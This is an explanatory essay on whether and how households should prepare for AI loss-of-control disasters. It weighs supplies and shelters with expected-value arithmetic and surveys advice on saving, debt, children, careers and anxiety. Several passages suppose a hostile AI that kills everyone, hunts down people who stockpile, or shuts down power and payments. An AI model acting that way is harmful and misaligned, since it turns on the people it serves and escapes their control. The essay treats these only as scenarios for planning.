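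Supplies also go out of date. The British campaign recommends checking them every six months. An easier method is to store what the household already eats, use the oldest tins first and replace them on the next shopping trip. Without such a habit, enthusiasm tends to fade. In *Action stations*, Driscoll (2026) recalls that he bought batteries, candles, a camping light and a power pack when Russia put its nuclear forces on alert in 2022, but never got round to the food or water.

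People who wait for an alarm before stocking up can also leave others without supplies. Suppose a shop has 1,000 tins for 500 customers, who usually buy two each. If the first 200 customers take five each, the other 300 get nothing. If they had bought the extra tins over several months, suppliers would have had time to restock. *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that British ministers published their advice quietly with this danger in mind. Sales of tinned food, wind-up radios and torches jumped anyway, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg.

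Buying gradually is also easier on a household's budget. A friend with several children and little money asked Killjoy whether to go into credit card debt to stockpile food and water. Killjoy said no, and suggested spending an extra $5 to $10 on long-lasting food each shopping trip, if the friend could afford it.

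## How to weigh the cost and benefit of preparing

A few extra tins of food each week and a $39,000 shelter both offer some protection, but a household could spend the money on something else. To compare them, the household has to estimate how likely each kind of disaster is, how much each purchase would help and what it costs. The usual way to combine these estimates is to calculate the expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one in ten chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $10.

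Philosophers often favor expected utility, which measures how much a person prefers each outcome rather than how many dollars it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's slogan as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. Dollars are easier to work with, but losing $1,500 hurts a family behind on its rent much more than a rich one.

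### The rule, and why extinction drops out

For a measure such as storing water, the calculation is

net benefit = (p₁ × b₁) + (p₂ × b₂) + … − cost

Each p is the probability of one outcome, and each b is the dollar value of the difference the measure makes to the household in that outcome. If the measure makes no difference, b is zero, however bad the outcome is.

If an AI kills everyone regardless of what they have stored, the benefit of preparing (b) is zero, so p × b is zero whether the probability (p) is 1% or 60%. Suppose Anna and David both see a 15% chance of a survivable disaster, but Anna puts extinction at 2% and David at 50%. David has no more reason than Anna to store water. He may have slightly less, because if he survived the disaster, he would be more likely to die soon afterwards anyway.

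Preparing has no benefit if everyone dies, but it can still help in other outcomes. A high probability of extinction therefore weakens the case for preparing mainly by making those outcomes less likely. Someone who is 95% sure that everyone will die can assign at most a 5% probability to disasters in which stored water would help.

### A worked example

The following numbers are assumptions, and they apply to one adult over the next ten years:

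- The chance of a survivable disaster is 15%.
- Basic measures cost $1,500 in money and time.
- They cut the person's risk of dying in the disaster from 2.0% to 1.5%.
- Avoiding that person's death is worth $10 million.

The benefit is 15% × 0.5% × $10 million, or $7,500. The cost is $1,500, which is roughly the week and few hundred pounds that *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* (Norman, 2026) suggests spending, if the week is worth about $1,000. The person therefore gains $6,000 overall.

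The $10 million figure describes how people value small changes in risk, not the amount for which someone would agree to die. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent about one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Using that value would raise the benefit of the basic measures to $10,650.

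Suppose the same person considers a $39,000 shelter that would cut the risk by a further 0.1 percentage points. The benefit is 15% × 0.1% × $10 million, or $1,500, so the shelter costs 26 times what it is worth. Even if the disaster were certain, the shelter would be worth only $10,000.

That price, from Horn's *Last line of defense*, covers only the protective shell, which holds up to four people. If all four benefited equally, the return would be $6,000. Horn estimates that an independent power supply would add about $12,000 and food $1,200 per person per year, so four people would pay about $55,800 for the first year. Many bunkers cost far more. Ron Hubbard, the Texan shelter seller, told Fortune (2024) that his cost $500,000 on average. To justify that price for one person, a bunker would have to cut the risk of death in the disaster by 33 percentage points, but only 1.5 points of risk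 remain.

However, an average over all survivable disasters can obscure a rare one in which the shelter would help much more. Cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points in a disaster with a 15% chance is worth the same as cutting it by 30 points in a deadly pandemic with a one in 2,000 chance. Someone who put the chance of that pandemic at 1% would estimate a benefit of $30,000 per occupant, or $120,000 for a family of four. The family could then defend buying the shelter, provided they would be inside in time and it worked as promised. They would need good reasons, beyond a general fear of AI, for both the 1% and the 30 points.

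The value people place on their own lives also helps to explain why billionaires buy shelters. With the other assumptions unchanged, the $39,000 shelter is worth its price for one person who values avoiding their own death at $260 million. Valuing it that highly means being willing to pay $260,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which a billionaire might do without hesitation.

### Adding the risk of becoming a target

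Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a hostile AI that singles out people who visibly prepare. If preparing added x to a person's risk of death in that future, the expected loss would be

1% × x × $10 million

This cancels the $6,000 net gain when x is 6 percentage points, for example if the risk of death rises from 30% to 36%. x would have to be 60 points if the chance of such an AI were 0.1%, but only 0.6 points if the chance were 10%.

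A 6-point rise seems too high for a household that has only stored food, since such a household poses almost no threat to an AI. Someone who thinks selective targeting is much more likely than 1% still has reason to store food and water discreetly rather than not at all, because they can easily reduce x by adding to ordinary grocery orders and not posting photographs of the supplies.

### Which numbers change the answer

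Because the basic measures return five times their cost, any one of the assumptions can be wrong by a factor of five before the gain disappears:

| Assumption | Value in the example | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a survivable disaster | 15% | 3% |
| Cut in the risk of death | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Value of avoiding the death | $10 million | $2 million |
| Cost | $1,500 | $7,500 |

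Several smaller errors together can have the same effect. If the chance, the reduction in risk and the value of a life are each half as large as assumed, the benefit falls to about $940, which is less than the measures cost.

The half-point cut in risk is the least supported of these numbers, since researchers haven't shown that household kits reduce deaths. It also varies most between households. Someone who already has tinned food, bottled water and cash may gain almost nothing from another $1,500 of supplies, while someone who depends on electrical medical equipment could cut their risk by far more than half a point with a backup battery. The first few purchases probably provide most of the protection, so a household that doubts that the full kit is worth the money can spend only $200 on water, medicine and a torch.

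### When the probabilities are guesses

The 15% figure can also be disputed. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises arguments that give a surprising claim a probability of, say, 1% without much new evidence, and then rely on the enormous stakes to make the case. People can nearly always name more such disasters, and a household that bought protection against each one would soon run out of money.

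This is a good objection to equipment that helps in only one imagined disaster. It is weaker against stored water, which a household needs to buy only once however many disasters someone names. Stored water is also useful in ordinary emergencies, but these kill a much smaller share of the people they affect, so a household can't simply add the chance of a blackout to the 15%.

Forecasters faced a similar problem in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a good track record, estimated that staying in London carried about a 24 in a million risk of death from a nuclear attack. For someone with 50 years left to live, that meant an expected loss of about ten hours. The group did not recommend leaving, because moving would be a nuisance and disrupt people's work. Later that month, Peter Scoblic gave heavily qualified figures that implied a 3.2% chance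 that London would be hit, about 270 times the group's estimate of that chance. On his figures, staying would have meant an expected loss of roughly 110 days, and leaving would have been the better choice.

Even within the group, forecasters disagreed widely. For Samotsvety's October update (2022), seven of them estimated the chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine within a month if Russia used a nuclear weapon there. Their answers ranged from 0.001% to 30%. The group discarded the highest and lowest answers to each question and averaged the rest. Its final estimate of the loss from staying in London ranged from 2 to 300 hours. It still thought that most readers would lose more by moving away for one to three months, although the decision had become closer.

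A household can use the break-even point in the same way. People who are unsure whether the chance of a survivable disaster is 5% or 40% don't need to settle the question, because both are above the 3% break-even point. If they are unsure whether it is 1% or 5%, they need to think harder or find a cheaper version of the measures.

Guesswork is also a reason to distrust options that look unusually good. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes the optimizer's curse. Every estimate of a measure's value contains errors, and the measure with the highest estimate has probably been overestimated. The errors are likely to be larger for more speculative measures. A person who scores twenty survival products and buys the one with the best score should expect it to be less useful than its score suggests.

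### Pascal's mugging

Expected-value reasoning fails badly if someone is free to invent the outcomes. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who tells the mathematician Blaise Pascal that he has magical powers and asks for his wallet in return for a reward the next day. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. That promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

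Anyone selling preparation for AI could use the same trick. *The Prep Window*, an unsigned web page, explicitly bases its case for early preparation on Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. The page says that preparing early is cheap and being unprepared could be catastrophic. This argument can't justify an expensive measure, because it assumes that the cost is small. It also leaves out b, the difference that preparing would make.

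Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the mugger's offer. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the objection that Pascal's wager ignores other possible gods. A tiny chance that a future AI will reward people who built bunkers could be offset by an equally tiny chance that it will punish them. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to distinguish one very small probability from another, and that people then sometimes have good reason to treat the chance as zero.

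Accepting and refusing bets on tiny chances of enormous gains both lead to problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it always lets a large enough prize outweigh a tiny probability. They show that reckless theories conflict with very plausible principles of choice and let any chance of an infinite payoff outweigh all finite ones. The alternative is a timid theory, which can allow someone to turn down an enormous gain to avoid a very slight increase in risk.

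A household doesn't have to settle this. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that people needn't worry about Pascal's mugging when a risk is at least one in a million. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours and hardly ever cause a fatal crash, yet pilots practise for engine failure and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging. In the worked example, the basic measures cut overall risk of death by 750 in a million, and the shelter cuts it by another 150 in a million. Both figures are well above one in a million, so the shelter is a bad purchase because of its price rather than because the probability is too small.

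### The same money spent on prevention

Preventing a disaster helps everyone, not only the household that stored food. A household with $39,000 could give it to an organisation working on AI safety instead of buying the shelter. Suppose also that spending $100 million on such work lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.01 percentage points, and that smaller gifts do proportionally less. A gift of $39,000 then lowers that chance by about one in 26 million.

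For a purely self-interested person, the donation is worth 39 cents, the shelter $1,500 and the basic measures $7,500. That person should therefore take the basic measures, skip the shelter and donate nothing.

The answer is very different for an altruist who counts every life equally. With 8 billion people alive, the gift saves 312 lives on average, while a full shelter saves 0.0006. The shelter would save more lives only if prevention were about 500,000 times less effective than assumed.

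An altruist has better alternatives than a shelter, though. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* warns against confusing the $10 million value of a life, which reflects what people will pay to reduce their own risk, with the $5,000 it costs a donor to save someone else's life through GiveWell. GiveWell looks for very cost-effective charities, and at $5,000 per life, a $39,000 donation would save about eight people. If AI safety work were 40 times less effective than assumed, donating to it would do about as much good.

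Nobody can test the $100 million figure directly. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ways to estimate what such work achieves, and rates randomised trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. Some projects may achieve nothing, or help developers build dangerous systems sooner. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that the calculation also comes closer to a Pascal's mugging if the donor counts septillions of people who might live in the distant future. The commenter agrees, however, that a 10% chance of extinction would deserve attention for the sake of people alive today.

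Strictly, the altruist should also donate the $1,500 for basic measures, since donating it would save about 12 lives on the same assumptions. But that reasoning also rules out holidays and new shoes, and few people live by it. Someone who keeps part of their income for themselves can spend some of that part on basic measures such as water.

People face the same choice with their time. For someone earning $78,000 a year, the shelter costs half a year's pay before tax. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates that one more early-career safety researcher does as much good as donations of a few million dollars a year, but warns that the result depends heavily on numbers nobody knows. Someone who lacks the right skills or a job offer couldn't expect to achieve anything like that in six months, but could still write to a legislator in an afternoon. Even Horn, who hopes to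 sell shelters, thinks most effort should go into preventing the biological catastrophe they are meant for, and says he works on shelters because that work suits him better.

A self-interested person also has more reason to support public spending than to give alone, because a voter who would gain 39 cents from a private gift could gain thousands of dollars from a tax that everyone pays. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios it considers, a country should spend at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the danger from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. The right amount depends on how well the spending works.

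### Choices that do tolerably well under many forecasts

Decision analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes. Choosing the option that looks best under a single forecast is then risky. One alternative is to see how each option does under several forecasts and avoid any option that could turn out very badly.

The next table does this for one person, using the earlier assumptions. The first three forecasts differ only in the chance of a survivable disaster. The fourth includes a 2% chance of a pandemic in which the shelter cuts the risk of death by 30 percentage points.

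| Forecast | Do nothing | Basic measures | Basic measures and shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of disaster | $0 | −$1,000 | −$39,900 |
| 15% chance | $0 | $6,000 | −$31,500 |
| 40% chance | $0 | $18,500 | −$16,500 |
| 15% chance, including the deadly pandemic | $0 | $6,000 | $27,000 |

Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option under the same forecast. The largest regret from doing nothing is $27,000, and from the basic measures alone it is $21,000, both in the last row. The largest regret from the shelter is $39,900, in the first row. A person who wants to minimize their largest regret would therefore choose the basic measures without the shelter.

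This method doesn't require a probability for each forecast, but its result depends on which forecasts are in the table. If the pandemic had a 3% chance instead of 2%, the worst regret for the basic measures would rise to $51,000, and the shelter would become the better choice under this method. A single alarming forecast can decide the result, so anyone using the method should include only forecasts they could defend to a sceptical friend.

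Buying in stages requires less arithmetic. Water, medicine and a respirator are cheap enough to buy now and useful under nearly all the forecasts. A household can put off buying the shelter. If a pandemic began suddenly, shelters might sell out before the household could buy one. But the price might also fall, and Horn hopes that people will eventually be able to build simple versions from common plastic and air filters.

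### When to calculate again

Along with its estimate of the danger, Samotsvety advised readers to leave major cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, because that would make the danger about ten times greater. People who choose such a trigger in advance don't have to redo the calculation after every frightening headline, and they are less likely to explain away the event if it happens.

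For loss of control, a trigger should be something that would change a number in the calculation by a large factor:

- An AI agent shuts down power, payments or food distribution for more than a few days. This raises the chance of a survivable disaster, and may justify storing supplies for a month instead of two weeks.
- Biologists report that someone has made, or nearly made, a dangerous mirror organism or a pathogen designed to spread unnoticed. If this raised the chance of the deadly pandemic from one in 2,000 to one in 200, the shelter would return $60,000 for a family of four, and only $15,000 for someone living alone.
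- Investigators find that an AI system has searched for and harmed people because they had supplies or opposed AI. The 1% chance of selective targeting would then be too low.
- Researchers publish a good study of whether household kits save lives, which could move the half-point cut in either direction.
- Governments agree on limits to dangerous AI development and can check that companies obey them. The household could then let some of its preparations lapse.

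A billionaire's new bunker or a famous researcher's higher estimate of extinction would barely change any number in the calculation.

A household can wait for a trigger event only with measures it could still carry out afterward, such as leaving a city while the roads are open. It would need to buy water beforehand. Changes at home are also a reason to reweigh the costs and benefits, since a baby who needs formula or a parent who starts using an oxygen machine can change the benefit of a backup supply more than a year of AI news can.

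## Savings, debt, work and children under loss-of-control risk

A person who had planned to retire early asked on an online forum whether fear of AI should change that plan. They were at least ten years from retirement and put the chance of a runaway AI in the coming decades at more than 5%. If they had terminal cancer, they wrote, they would quit work immediately, see more of family and friends, pay for more experiences and perhaps sell the house. They wondered whether a 5% chance of disaster called for some of the same changes. They considered taking a sabbatical of one to five years, during which they would learn more about where AI was heading, or keeping the job and the house but saving less for retirement, or nothing, and spending the money on living instead.

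The comparison with cancer exaggerates the danger the writer believes in. A terminal diagnosis makes death almost certain within a short time, while a 5% risk over decades is closer to the risks people already live with. An American aged 40 has more than a one in ten chance of dying before 65, and few people stop working because of it. The comparison would fit better for someone who saw an 80% chance of extinction within three years, though even that person might well need an income after those three years.

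### People who have stopped saving

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. He has not paid into his 401(k), an American retirement account run through an employer, for a decade. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he sees a greater than 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction in less than ten years.

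Centrum.cz's *Expert na umělou inteligenci přestal spořit na důchod*, a Czech account of the same interview, warns readers not to treat Soares's choice as a guide. It cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, in which about 68% thought superintelligence was more likely to have good consequences than bad ones. Between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Someone who shares the surveyed researchers' views has much less reason than Soares to stop saving.

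Elon Musk reaches the same conclusion from the opposite forecast, that AI will create so much wealth that savings won't matter, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Personal finance and AI experts interviewed by Business Insider advised people to keep saving, according to the Kazakh news site MGorod. Soares's and Musk's reasoning holds only if people are very unlikely to still have to pay rent at 70.

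Other people have made smaller changes. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes the economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon, who were taking an extra holiday, partly with money they weren't saving for college. The couple expected AI to be smarter than most people before their children, then 8 and 6, reached college age. Everyone Marketplace interviewed who expected an AI revolution admitted they might be wrong.

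Fear of AI may also give people a reason to put off saving when they were already inclined to. Fortune (2022) reported a Fidelity survey in which 45% of workers aged 18 to 35 saw no point in saving for retirement until things returned to normal. The article attributed their mood to the pandemic, war, inflation and climate change, and didn't mention AI.

### The case for an ordinary life

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks that AGI built reasonably soon would very likely destroy everything of value. Yet his *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) tells readers who share this fear that "Normal Life is Worth Living". An ordinary future could still come, because progress might stall or regulation might keep AI out of much of the economy. People who had made no plans for that future would worry about it in the meantime, and might find it hard to admit they were wrong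 about AI if doing so meant facing ruin.

He also thinks living as if there were no tomorrow might be fun for perhaps a month, but after years of it people would feel empty and dread the future. He recommends doing the most important things on a bucket list early and giving a little more weight to fun. Anyone who goes much further may lose touch with friends and colleagues who still expect to grow old. People who are broke or burnt out are also less able to help if they later get a chance to reduce the danger.

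The claim about fun rests on his own observation, and he allows that people differ. His argument that people will have time to suffer from reckless choices also weakens as the expected date gets closer. In 2023 he could say that this was true even on the most extreme forecasts, which made doom likely within the decade. Someone who now expects the end in 2028 would live with those choices for only two years if the forecast were right. His argument that the forecast might be wrong is as strong as ever, since that person would then still be alive and in debt in 2029.

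Mowshowitz compares the situation to the Cold War, when, he says, RAND staff who worked on nuclear strategy didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Any who did reach old age would have needed the money. Mowshowitz, who gives no source for the story, thinks their view was perhaps not so crazy given how close the world came to nuclear war, but he still says that such a risk shouldn't radically change most people's lives.

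He therefore advises saving most of what one would have saved for retirement anyway. Money also gives people more choices in strange futures. Americans who need their retirement savings early can usually withdraw them all in about a week, though they pay income tax and a 10% penalty. A comment on *No one in my org puts money in their pension* adds that means tests generally ignore retirement accounts, and that creditors who win a lawsuit can't take a 401(k). These advantages could matter to someone who loses a job to AI long before AI does them any other harm.

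He advises against all debt except a mortgage. Most loans require payments from the first month, so borrowers would have to repay some of the money even if AI later ended the world. This weakens the argument, sometimes put to people who fear AI, that they should borrow heavily if they mean what they say because they will never have to repay. Someone who borrows $50,000 at 8% over ten years pays about $607 a month, which adds up to about $36,400 after five years and $72,800 over the full term. Borrowing gets them little unless they are very sure of the date and have an excellent use for the money.

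### Todd and Levin

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends saving heavily in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), because human wages might eventually collapse. He also suggests getting to know well-informed people, seeking citizenship in a country likely to control AI wealth, and finding a safe place outside a big city. In an August 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, he argues that people may be powerless if AI brings either death or limitless abundance, so they should plan for the futures in which their choices make a difference, as with storing water.

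According to Todd, citizenship matters because a government can tax the AI companies on its territory and share the money among its citizens. He thinks someone who moved to the United States on a work visa might be able to apply for citizenship after five to seven years if everything went well. Todd, who is British, says he isn't doing this himself, because it would be too much of a sacrifice.

John-Clark Levin expects AGI sooner than most people do, with a better than even chance before 2030 and more than 80% before 2037. He thinks the future will then probably go very well or very badly. Levin (2026), in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, draws several conclusions about how to live now:

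- Spend more on experiences today, such as a family trip to Italy.
- Avoid motorcycles, binge drinking and other dangers, because future medicine may greatly extend a healthy life.
- Don't rush into having children.
- Keep offline copies of irreplaceable files.
- Don't treat an illness or disability as permanent.
- Don't make large personal sacrifices for the environment, which AGI may make easier to repair.
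- Learn to enjoy slow activities, such as gardening or reading.
- See elderly relatives often, since they may die before the new medicine arrives.
- Assume that AI will one day identify people in today's public photographs and videos.
- Make friends and become someone others trust.
- Practise virtues such as kindness, because intelligence will no longer set people apart.

Much of this is good advice whether or not AGI arrives. One commenter called nearly all of it harmless, except the advice on health and the environment. The health advice is the riskiest. Levin predicts that most paralysed people who are middle-aged or younger will walk again, and suggests that patients should often prioritise staying alive over risky treatments that might cure them today. A patient who turned down a good treatment for this reason could wait decades for a better one that never came.

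The three writers differ most on money and children:

| Question | Mowshowitz | Todd | Levin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | Save most of the usual amount | Save as much as possible | If young, usually spend now instead of after 2050 |
| Children | Have them | Wait if five years would make no difference | Don't rush |
| Assumption that matters most | An ordinary future may still come | Money may still be useful after AGI | AGI will soon bring abundance or disaster |

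### Spending now or later

Levin favours taking the Italy trip now because he expects the money to be worth little later. If AGI goes well, everyone will be so rich that the price of a holiday will hardly matter, and if it goes badly, the traveller may be dead. He warns readers not to max out their credit cards, but thinks people in their thirties or younger will usually get more from a dollar spent today than from one spent after 2050.

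A commenter objected that it might be better to skip the trip and invest the money, because during an AI boom $1,000 could become $1 million by 2040 and buy things that don't exist yet. That would require returns of about 64% a year for 14 years. Levin replied that few people have access to investments with such high expected returns. He also thought governments would probably limit what the owners of capital could buy, and that an extra $7,500 invested would make no measurable difference to anyone's share of a vastly richer world.

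Another commenter was more worried about unemployment. Most people don't have time before AGI to save enough to live on for life, but savings would still support them for longer. Savings matter more outside the United States, in countries without large AI companies to tax.

Todd agrees that money could grow a hundredfold or more, and imagines using it for treatments that extend life. He also points out that spending 20% more for the next five years might buy an extra holiday each year, a small benefit compared with the harm of reaching old age without a pension. He cites Merton's portfolio problem, a standard economic model of how much to spend and save when the future is uncertain. By his account, it implies that people should spend only 1% or 2% more than they otherwise would, even if there is a high chance that money becomes useless.

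*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes a much larger cut. It suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement, and saving that percentage of the normal amount. Someone who normally saves $10,000 a year and puts this chance at 30% would save $3,000. Taken strictly, the rule treats savings as worthless in every future with transformative AI. According to the post, this may not hold, since governments might provide no basic income or too little, and its early calculations favoured saving somewhat more. The post makes an exception for people who expect to lose their jobs soon.

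Levin's advice works best if AGI is almost certain to bring either abundance or death. Anyone who thinks people might survive AGI and still have to pay for housing should save more, as Todd suggests, and so should anyone who thinks AGI may not come for decades. They can still visit Italy if they can afford it without borrowing.

### Having children

Mowshowitz advises people to have children if they want them. He thinks children make their parents' lives and the world better even if the world then ends, and says he would much prefer a short existence to none. People who think it is wrong to create a life that may end in childhood will reject this view, and no forecast can settle the moral question.

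Todd suggests, more narrowly, that people who would be equally happy to start a family now or in five years have reason to wait, though he calls this a little controversial. He thinks they could use the time to earn money or work on AI safety, and would know more by then about whether AI was going well. He says waiting would be a real sacrifice for many others.

Levin expects fertility medicine to improve so much that having a child in the 2030s will be about as routine for women in their forties as it is for women in their thirties today. Women could then take longer to find the right partner.

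Suppose a 36-year-old woman waits five years because of this prediction. She loses little if the medicine arrives, but if it doesn't, she will be 41, an age at which IVF with a woman's own eggs usually fails. Freezing her eggs at 36 would preserve some of her chance of having a child. A couple in their mid-twenties could wait as long with much less risk. Levin's reason for waiting is therefore weakest for older women, who are the most likely to need the medicine.

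Todd's reason depends on clearer information arriving within five years, not on new medicine. Experts could still be divided by then, and a couple who had waited would face the same decision with less time left.

### Work, and which choices can be undone

A decision is reversible if a person who regrets it can, without unacceptable losses, get back to roughly where they would have been. When forecasts are poor, reversible choices are safer because people can change them as they learn more.

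Pausing retirement saving is fairly reversible. Suppose a 30-year-old who saves $5,000 a year stops for five years, and investments earn 5% a year after inflation. At 65 they would have about $119,000 less than if they had continued. They could close that gap by saving about $1,800 more a year from age 35. A pause costs more if an employer matches contributions, since the worker usually can't claim the missed match later. A worried employee could therefore contribute enough to get the full match and pause only the rest.

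Quitting a career is harder to undo. Someone earning $78,000 a year who stops work for two years gives up $156,000 before tax. If they return to a job that pays 5% less, they lose another $78,000 over 20 years. A surgeon or a researcher might not be able to return to their profession at all. For the person on the forum, an agreed leave of absence makes more sense than resigning, because it would provide much of the same free time and they would keep their job. Students can sometimes take leave too. In 2023, Marketplace described Josh Clymer as likely to drop out of Columbia University because of AI. He had to decide while a degree might still have proved useful.

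Mowshowitz advises people not to leave a job yet just because AI might replace it, as earlier predictions about which jobs would go were wrong. He is also cautious about quitting to work on AI safety, because he thinks people who enter the field to help usually end up making AI more capable, which increases the danger.

Todd is more encouraging. He told Qureshi in May 2026 that AI safety organisations need managers, writers and policy staff as well as technical researchers, and that people without a background in AI can often move into such work within months. He considers three timelines, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and doesn't think everyone should plan for the shortest. A senior official has influence now, while a new graduate may have more to offer after some years of training.

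For people staying in ordinary jobs, he recommends skills that AI is bad at, such as dealing with people, managing messy projects and skilled physical work. Automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI that reads scans has left them plenty of other work, and those in America earn around $500,000 a year. Cash machines halved the staff each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for 20 years. Teller numbers fell only when people began banking on their phones.

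He therefore doesn't think a student who could become a consultant should retrain as a plumber. Consultants' wages may fall and plumbers' wages may rise, but it could be a long time before plumbers earn more than consultants. These examples are reassuring about the next few years, but they don't apply to AI that can do every part of a job.

Todd also suggests doing urgent things now and putting off whatever AI may soon do better. He chose to write about AI before effective altruism because he could return to effective altruism if AI progress slowed. The same reasoning counts against spending five years on a project that AI may soon finish in an afternoon, unless the person would enjoy the work.

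### Buying shares in AI companies

Workers who may lose their jobs to AI could buy shares in companies that would profit from replacing them. A computer science student commenting on *How much money should we be saving for retirement* plans to do this and expects a thousandfold return. Someone replied that the plan was reasonable but suggested some diversification.

The shares would protect against losing a job more than against losing control of AI. They would be worthless if everyone died, and might fall sharply if a serious accident led governments to shut down large projects. They would also fail if whoever gained power ignored existing property rights. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money. Its main concern is close to gradual disempowerment, and a small shareholder would be as exposed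 to that as anyone else.

Mowshowitz objects that investing in AI companies gives them more money and ambition, which speeds up the development he fears. In 2023 he made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft because he thought they had so much cash that their share prices barely affected what they could spend. That exception is weaker if such a company has to borrow or sell shares to pay for data centres.

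How much an investment helps a company also depends on how the investor buys. Money put into a private company's funding round goes to the company. Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange pays another investor, and helps the company only by slightly raising its share price, which makes it easier for the company to raise money by selling new shares or to reward its staff with shares.

The harm from one investor is tiny but falls on everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra $10 billion for a reckless company raises the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. A $10,000 investment in that company would then raise it by one in 10 billion, which, with 8 billion people, amounts to 0.8 deaths on average. If other investors would have supplied 95% of the money anyway, the figure falls to 0.04. Someone who wants protection against unemployment can avoid the problem by holding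 a broad fund, which already contains many companies that would gain from AI, or by keeping more cash.

### Living with dread

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 150 million views within days. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

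Some people become less upset with time. *Things look bleak for white collar jobs due to AI*, written by a layman who had just learned how AI might affect the economy, describes several days of spiralling before his reaction unexpectedly changed on the seventh day. Another person, writing online about short timelines, had mostly returned to their usual happiness but still felt small flashes of sadness every day. Two accounts can't show how most people react, and people who never recovered may be less likely to write about it.

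Research on climate change provides better evidence. *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman et al., 2021) reports a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and 39% were hesitant to have children. Fear of a distant catastrophe can evidently disrupt many people's daily lives, though the survey relied on respondents' own accounts of the cause.

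Acting with other people may help people cope. Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change anxiety and mental health*, studied 284 American students. Those with more severe climate anxiety tended to have more symptoms of depression, but the link was weaker among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning. It was not weaker among those who took individual action, such as recycling. The researchers questioned the students only once, so healthier students may have been more able to campaign. But the result fits Todd's comment to Qureshi that he feels a bit less stressed when he has worked out what he can do and is doing his best.

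Following the news all day probably makes stress worse. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014), in *Media's Role in Broadcasting Acute Stress Following the Boston Marathon Bombings*, found that people who took in six or more hours of coverage a day in the week after the bombings reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near them. Distressed people may also seek out more news, which could explain part of the difference.

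Todd suggests choosing about five good sources and reading them at set times, with regular days offline. During the war in Ukraine, he followed a forecast of the chance of a nuclear strike on London, because a sharp rise might have been a reason to leave, and he ignored most other news. He also recommends exercise, time with friends and a good therapist. A therapist can treat panic or sleeplessness without judging whether the patient's estimate of the danger is correct.

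Parents have to decide how much to tell their children about the risk. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide it from his children, just as he wouldn't hide the risk of nuclear war. But he sees no use in telling them that they may not get to grow up, because that would upset them and they could do nothing about it.
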